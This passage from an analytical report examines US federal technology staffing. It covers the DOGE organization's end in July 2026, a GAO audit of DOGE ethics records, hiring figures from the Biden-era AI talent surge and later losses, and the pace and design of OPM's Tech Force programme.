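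FedScoop covered the audit in *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. Alder explained the missing replies well, but her opening sentence said only a fraction of the 206 "had paper trails" for training and disclosures. GAO had obtained information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. It could not determine what the rest of the 206 had done, because the White House and ten agencies had not provided the records.

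The audit broadly supports the press accounts of staff losses. Of the 127 digital experts and consultants, 107 had left their posts by 16 January 2026. The dismissals and resignations of February 2025 account for roughly 60 to 70 departures, though some of those people may have held other titles. GAO does not say why anyone left, so its figures do not show how many people DOGE dismissed.

GAO also cites a budget document that gives the US DOGE Service 49 full-time equivalent employees for the 2025 budget year, which began in October 2024. That figure measures hours worked over the year rather than headcount, but it still looks too low. Two hundred people working from October until the inauguration would alone add up to about 60 full-time equivalents, so the figure probably leaves out those months or some of the staff.

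### After 4 July 2026

The DOGE temporary organization ended on schedule. In its last post on X, DOGE said its "formal mission" was over but the effort against waste would continue (quoted in Fox Business, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*, 2026). It put its savings at $215 billion, a disputed total that its published receipts do not fully support. Vought told Congress there would be no closing report, according to Bogardus and Waldman's *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (2026).

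DOGE had faded as a central team long before. Musk left in May 2025, and many of his associates followed or took permanent jobs in agencies. In November Kupor told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a "centralized entity", while DOGE insisted through its own accounts that nothing had changed. Both statements were defensible, because most of DOGE's leaders had gone but the temporary organization still existed in law.

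FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken federal privacy law by giving DOGE access to the records of tens of millions of people. She also found that this could happen again even though the temporary organization had closed.

The permanent US DOGE Service continues, and the order sets no end date for it. In its April 2026 budget proposal, the White House asked Congress for $35 million for the service, down from $45 million a year earlier. House appropriators want quarterly reports on its hires and transfers, which could provide the regular headcount missing since the takeover.

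Its leaders now describe work much like that of the old Digital Service. At an industry event in May 2026, Gleason defined efficiency as making government easier for people to use, Government Executive (2026) reported. Her agenda includes faster purchasing, better sharing of health data and the adoption of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research. When FedScoop asked Ausley whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, he said the office was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies." He and Gleason have spent much of their time at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, working to make patients' health records easier to share. Gleason has since taken a job leading a health technology office there.

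The office is also helping other agencies recruit again, as the Digital Service did during the AI talent surge. It looks for mid-career people with management experience for its own posts, Ausley said, and its staff interview the early-career applicants to Tech Force.

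## Government figures: how many AI specialists were hired, lost and recruited again

The Biden administration published three sets of figures on the surge during 2024. In April the AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported applications, hires and plans to the president. The White House published a new hiring total in July, and OPM (2024) another in November. FedScoop's article on the order's 180-day mark, at the end of April, left out the hiring counts and the Defense Department's plans. Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* included both.

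The "tech talent programmes" in the table are the Digital Service, the US Digital Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, who are senior technologists on year-long assignments. Fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Date or period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month after the order | Up 288% on average | AI applications to the tech talent programmes | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
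| Published April 2024 | Up 2,325% | AI applications to the Digital Service, against earlier periods | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| 30 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 | More than 150 | AI and AI-enabling hires that agencies made themselves | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| By the end of August 2024 | 94 | AI and AI-enabling hires expected through the tech talent programmes | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
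| 26 July 2024 | More than 200 | Hires through the surge | White House, in Government Executive |
| 12 November 2024 | More than 250 | "AI Practitioners" onboarded in the past year | OPM |
| By the end of fiscal 2025 | More than 500 | Additional AI and AI-enabling hires planned, without the Defense Department | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |
| Fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 | More than 2,500 and more than 9,000 | The Defense Department's own plans | AI and Tech Talent Task Force |

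### Reading the application figures

An increase of 288% means 3.88 times as many applications, and the Digital Service's increase of 2,325% means just over 24 times as many. If the 507 applicants with AI or AI-enabling expertise are the later figure in the Digital Service's comparison, the earlier figure was about 21.

The 288% average is also hard to interpret. The task force listed increases of 2,325%, 604% and 176% for the three programmes and about 200% for agencies' own hiring. The simple average of these four figures is above 800%, so the 288% must be weighted towards the places with the most applicants. The task force did not explain the weighting. It compared applications with "previous cycles or periods", which may have differed in length between programmes.

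### Who counted as an AI hire

The programmes were expected to bring in 94 people, including 22 already hired by the end of March. The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps accounted for 86 of the 94. The task force classed 35 of those 86 as "AI-specific" and the other 51, who were in supporting roles, as "AI-enabling", so only about 40% were AI specialists in the sense most readers would assume. Government Executive said roughly three-quarters of the two programmes' 114 recruits work on AI, which is right only if AI-enabling staff are included.

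The task force gave no such split for the 150 or more people whom agencies had hired themselves, and it relied on the agencies to report their own numbers. For fiscal 2025, the Defense Department planned about 18 times as many hires in this category as all the other agencies combined. Defense is very large, but a gap that wide probably means it defined AI-enabling work more broadly.

### How close the surge came to 500

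In July 2024, Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* described the administration as "nearly halfway" to its goal of 500. That counts every hire since October 2023, but the task force had meant 500 in addition to the roughly 172 people agencies and programmes had hired by the end of March. By the task force's measure, the July total included only about 30 hires towards the goal, and OPM's November total about 80, less than a sixth of the 500.

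These numbers are rough, because officials put "more than" in front of nearly every total. The agencies also had until September 2025. Still, the programmes alone had planned 72 hires between April and August, enough to bring the March total to 244 without any further agency hires. OPM's November figure of "over 250" is barely higher. Either the programmes fell short, agencies almost stopped hiring, or OPM counted a narrower group. The third explanation may be part of the reason, since "AI Practitioners" sounds narrower than "AI and AI-enabling" and OPM counted only people who had started work. But the July figure counted hires, as the task force had, and it had hardly risen either.

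Another 500 hires would not have been enough for the agencies, which told the task force that they needed over 350 professionals beyond those they planned to hire.

### The share of hires made by direct hire

Agencies used direct hire authority in about 30% of their announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs between the order and the April report. The share of hires could be very different, since one announcement may produce no hires or dozens. The Department of Homeland Security planned to use the authority to recruit all 50 members of its AI Corps.

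Neither the April report nor OPM's November release gives a share of hires. OPM should have been able to work out part of the answer from the quarterly reports Ahuja required, although those left out data scientists.

### How many were left by April 2025

The figures in the table don't subtract people who left, and the best-known estimate of the losses comes from one former official. Angelica Quirarte joined the administration in early 2024 to recruit technologists. She told Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year and that about 10% of them were still in government. That would mean about 225 had left and about 25 remained.

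Quirarte was well placed to know who had been hired but less able to know who had left, because she resigned after 23 days of the new administration, around 12 February 2025, two days before the dismissals at the US DOGE Service. Bennett does not explain how Quirarte arrived at 10%, and the White House and its budget office did not respond to his questions. Several other former officials told him that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's hires, which broadly supports her estimate but does not confirm the 10% figure.

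Some of those who had gone by April left for reasons other than the cuts. Quirarte, for example, left by choice. The surge had also brought in 21 Presidential Innovation Fellows by the end of March 2024 on one-year assignments. Unless agencies extended those assignments, all 21 would have finished by the end of March 2025 under any president.

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) provides a check based on personnel records from 11 agencies whose work affects health or safety. During 2025, these agencies lost 19% of their probationary employees, compared with 15% of all staff. More than two-thirds of the probationary employees who left did so voluntarily. At a 19% rate, about 48 of 250 surge hires would have left and about 200 would have remained. The Energy Department lost 34% of its probationary staff, and even at that rate about 165 of the 250 would have remained.

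The comparison is imperfect. The probationary employees in GAO's figures work in every occupation and include newly promoted managers. A resignation under pressure may also count as voluntary. Most importantly, the 11 agencies do not include the GSA, which housed two of the tech talent programmes, or the White House, which housed the third. AI staff there could have fared much worse than a new hire at the veterans' department. But most of the surge's early hires worked for agencies directly, so Quirarte's estimate can be right only if AI staff across the government left at several times the normal rate.

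The later history of the Digital Corps is another reason to doubt the 10%. In February 2025 a source told FedScoop that 55 of 70 fellows faced termination. Yet in July 2026 the Corps graduated its biggest class so far, Robles (2026) reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*. The fellowship lasts two years and the Corps had taken in no new class since Trump's return, so these must have been the 2024 recruits. The Corps already had about 80 fellows in spring 2024, most likely from two earlier classes, which suggests that a record class numbered at least 40. The task force had expected about two-thirds of the 2024 recruits to fill AI or AI-enabling roles. If the graduates had a similar mix, those in such roles would alone match the 25 people Quirarte thought remained in the whole government.

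The surge probably lost a large part of its recruits, possibly most of them, but 10% remaining looks too low.

Losses among technology staff in general are better documented, though the figures don't count AI staff separately. Alder, citing OPM data, wrote in FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) that by May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles since Trump took office. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) put the loss at almost 20,000 technology workers, apparently using a wider definition.

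### The design of Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force on 15 December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people for two-year terms. Most were to be early-career engineers and data scientists, with a few managers on leave from technology companies. Kupor told reporters he wanted the first group at work by the end of March 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches Tech Force to recruit technologists to government*.

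OPM advertises the jobs, gives applicants a technical assessment and sends agencies lists of those who pass. Agencies then choose whom to interview, make the offers, run background checks and pay the salaries. Applicants don't need a degree. Most posts are at grades GS-13 and GS-14, and pay can reach about $200,000. The Digital Corps, by comparison, starts its Washington fellows at GS-9, on $86,000.

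OPM named 29 companies as initial partners, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. They can help with training and recruiting, and they agreed to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs but did not promise to hire them. Managers on loan from the companies may keep company stock that they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved that arrangement in March 2026, but ethics experts worried that a manager could end up working on government projects that affect the stock's value. The first such manager started at OPM around June, when about 15 more were waiting to be matched with an agency.

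### From 10 people at work to about 500

FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that OPM had sent agencies the names of more than 700 candidates by mid-April 2026. The first two lists had 353 candidates for software engineering and 201 for data science. The Treasury's technology chief, Sam Corcos, announced that he had "already recruited over 100 people". Alder noted that it was unclear whether he meant people who had been offered jobs or people who had started work.

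On 27 May the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, said it had hired about 200 people and onboarded about 10. He expected more than 100 to be at work the next month and 300 to 500 by the end of summer. In June he said about 60 were at work, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. By Kupor's count, about 500 were at work by 17 November.

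Progress was therefore much faster after June, at nearly 90 people a month. At that rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in spring 2027, about a year after Kupor's original date. Hennecken, like Kupor, gave round numbers at public events. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) also reported about 500, but probably from the same remarks, so it adds little independent support.

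### Explanations for the pace

Officials mostly blamed the time between an offer and a first day at work. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that even if Hennecken brought her 300 people, her personnel office might need a month to onboard them. Her counterpart at the housing department, Eric Sidle, wanted 50 to 100 recruits, but in late May his department was only starting background checks on its selections. He defended OPM and said agencies' personnel offices had other priorities. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that those offices were confused about which hiring rules applied and were not used to choosing from a central list.

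*US Tech Force*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis written before anyone had started work, predicted some of these problems. It warned that security clearances usually take two to six months or more and that agencies would have to pay the salaries from their existing budgets. It also cited the Presidential Management Fellows programme as a precedent. OPM chose that programme's finalists but left the hiring to agencies, and over ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job.

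Pete Waterman directs FedRAMP, the GSA programme that sets security standards for cloud services used by the government. In a LinkedIn post, he complained that Tech Force made his team offer jobs to all the veterans before it could consider anyone else. The GSA put him on leave, as FedScoop's *FedRAMP director put on admin leave after veterans’ hiring preference comments* reported in August. The agency's head, Edward Forst, said he completely disagreed with Waterman and noted that veterans make up about 30% of the GSA's workforce. Alder later dated the post to August, but FedScoop's earlier article and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) both date it to July.

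Veterans' preference can make a manager pass over a favoured candidate or give up on a list of candidates. But it applies before an offer, so it cannot explain why about 190 of the 200 people hired by late May had not started work, whereas slow onboarding can. There is too little evidence to say which obstacle mattered more in the months since, when the pool of candidates was larger and the number at work was rising quickly.

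An OPM spokesperson told Alder in November that the agency was hiring on a rolling basis and that "we are going to hit our goal," without giving a date. OPM can still reach its goal of 1,000, but it missed the original deadline long ago.

### Whether Tech Force replaces the people who left

Critics see Tech Force as an attempt to repair damage the administration caused. Former federal technologists told FedScoop they found Tech Force ironic after the administration had closed 18F, the GSA's software team, and remade the Digital Service. Max Stier, who leads the Partnership for Public Service, said in a Miami Herald report that officials were "at best trying to recoup lost ground that they created". Alder wrote that the government's terminations and resignation offers had probably created some of the vacancies.

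Kupor presents Tech Force as a change in the kind of workforce the government has. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the administration still wanted a leaner government and that only 7% of federal workers were under 30. He argued that Tech Force differs from earlier programmes because agencies employ the recruits directly, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

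Tech Force is far too small to replace the losses. Five hundred recruits equal about 3% of the 16,500 lost from IT roles, and the full 1,000 would equal about 6%. The recruits are also less experienced. The first recruit at OPM had graduated from college the year before, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that candidates lacked the background typical of a GS-14.

The hiring rules made it harder for dismissed staff to return through the programme. Laid-off federal employees normally get priority for other government jobs they are qualified for. Kupor said this does not apply to Tech Force because it hires under Schedule A, which covers appointments outside the competitive process. Direct hire authority would have put laid-off employees with priority rights first but, unlike Schedule A, would have given veterans no preference. OPM may have had other reasons for choosing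 Schedule A, such as the fixed terms, but the choice led to Waterman's complaint and denied laid-off staff priority.

Some surge officials had predicted that the cuts would scare people away. Quirarte said that hiring more technologists would be "really hard". A pool of 700 candidates who had passed the assessments suggests that early-career applicants, at least, were still willing to join. It is weak evidence about experienced specialists, who were not the main target.

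### Comparing Tech Force with the surge

Tech Force's figure of 500 is double the surge's 250 over about the same time, but that doesn't necessarily mean the second campaign did twice as well. LawAI made a similar comparison to convey the scale of Tech Force, setting its planned 1,000 hires against the surge's 250 or so.

The totals measure different things. The surge's figures cover AI and AI-enabling roles at any level of seniority, filled through several programmes and agencies' own recruiting. Tech Force is a single programme for technologists in general, so a software engineer who replaces an old benefits system counts towards its total without doing any AI work. The surge's target of 500 excluded Defense Department hiring, but Tech Force recruits can join that department. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started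 its own recruiting drive, War Force, under Tech Force in June 2026. Kupor did not say how many of his 500 engineers worked at the Pentagon or how many worked on AI.

The Digital Corps is a closer match, since it also places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. Its 2024 class had 70 fellows, so Tech Force is already about seven times as large. But the Corps was designed to lead to a permanent government job, while Tech Force recruits who want to stay have to find a position themselves. Newhouse (2026) reported in November, in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, that a House bill would give federal tech fellows a faster route to permanent posts. The first Tech Force terms end in 2028.
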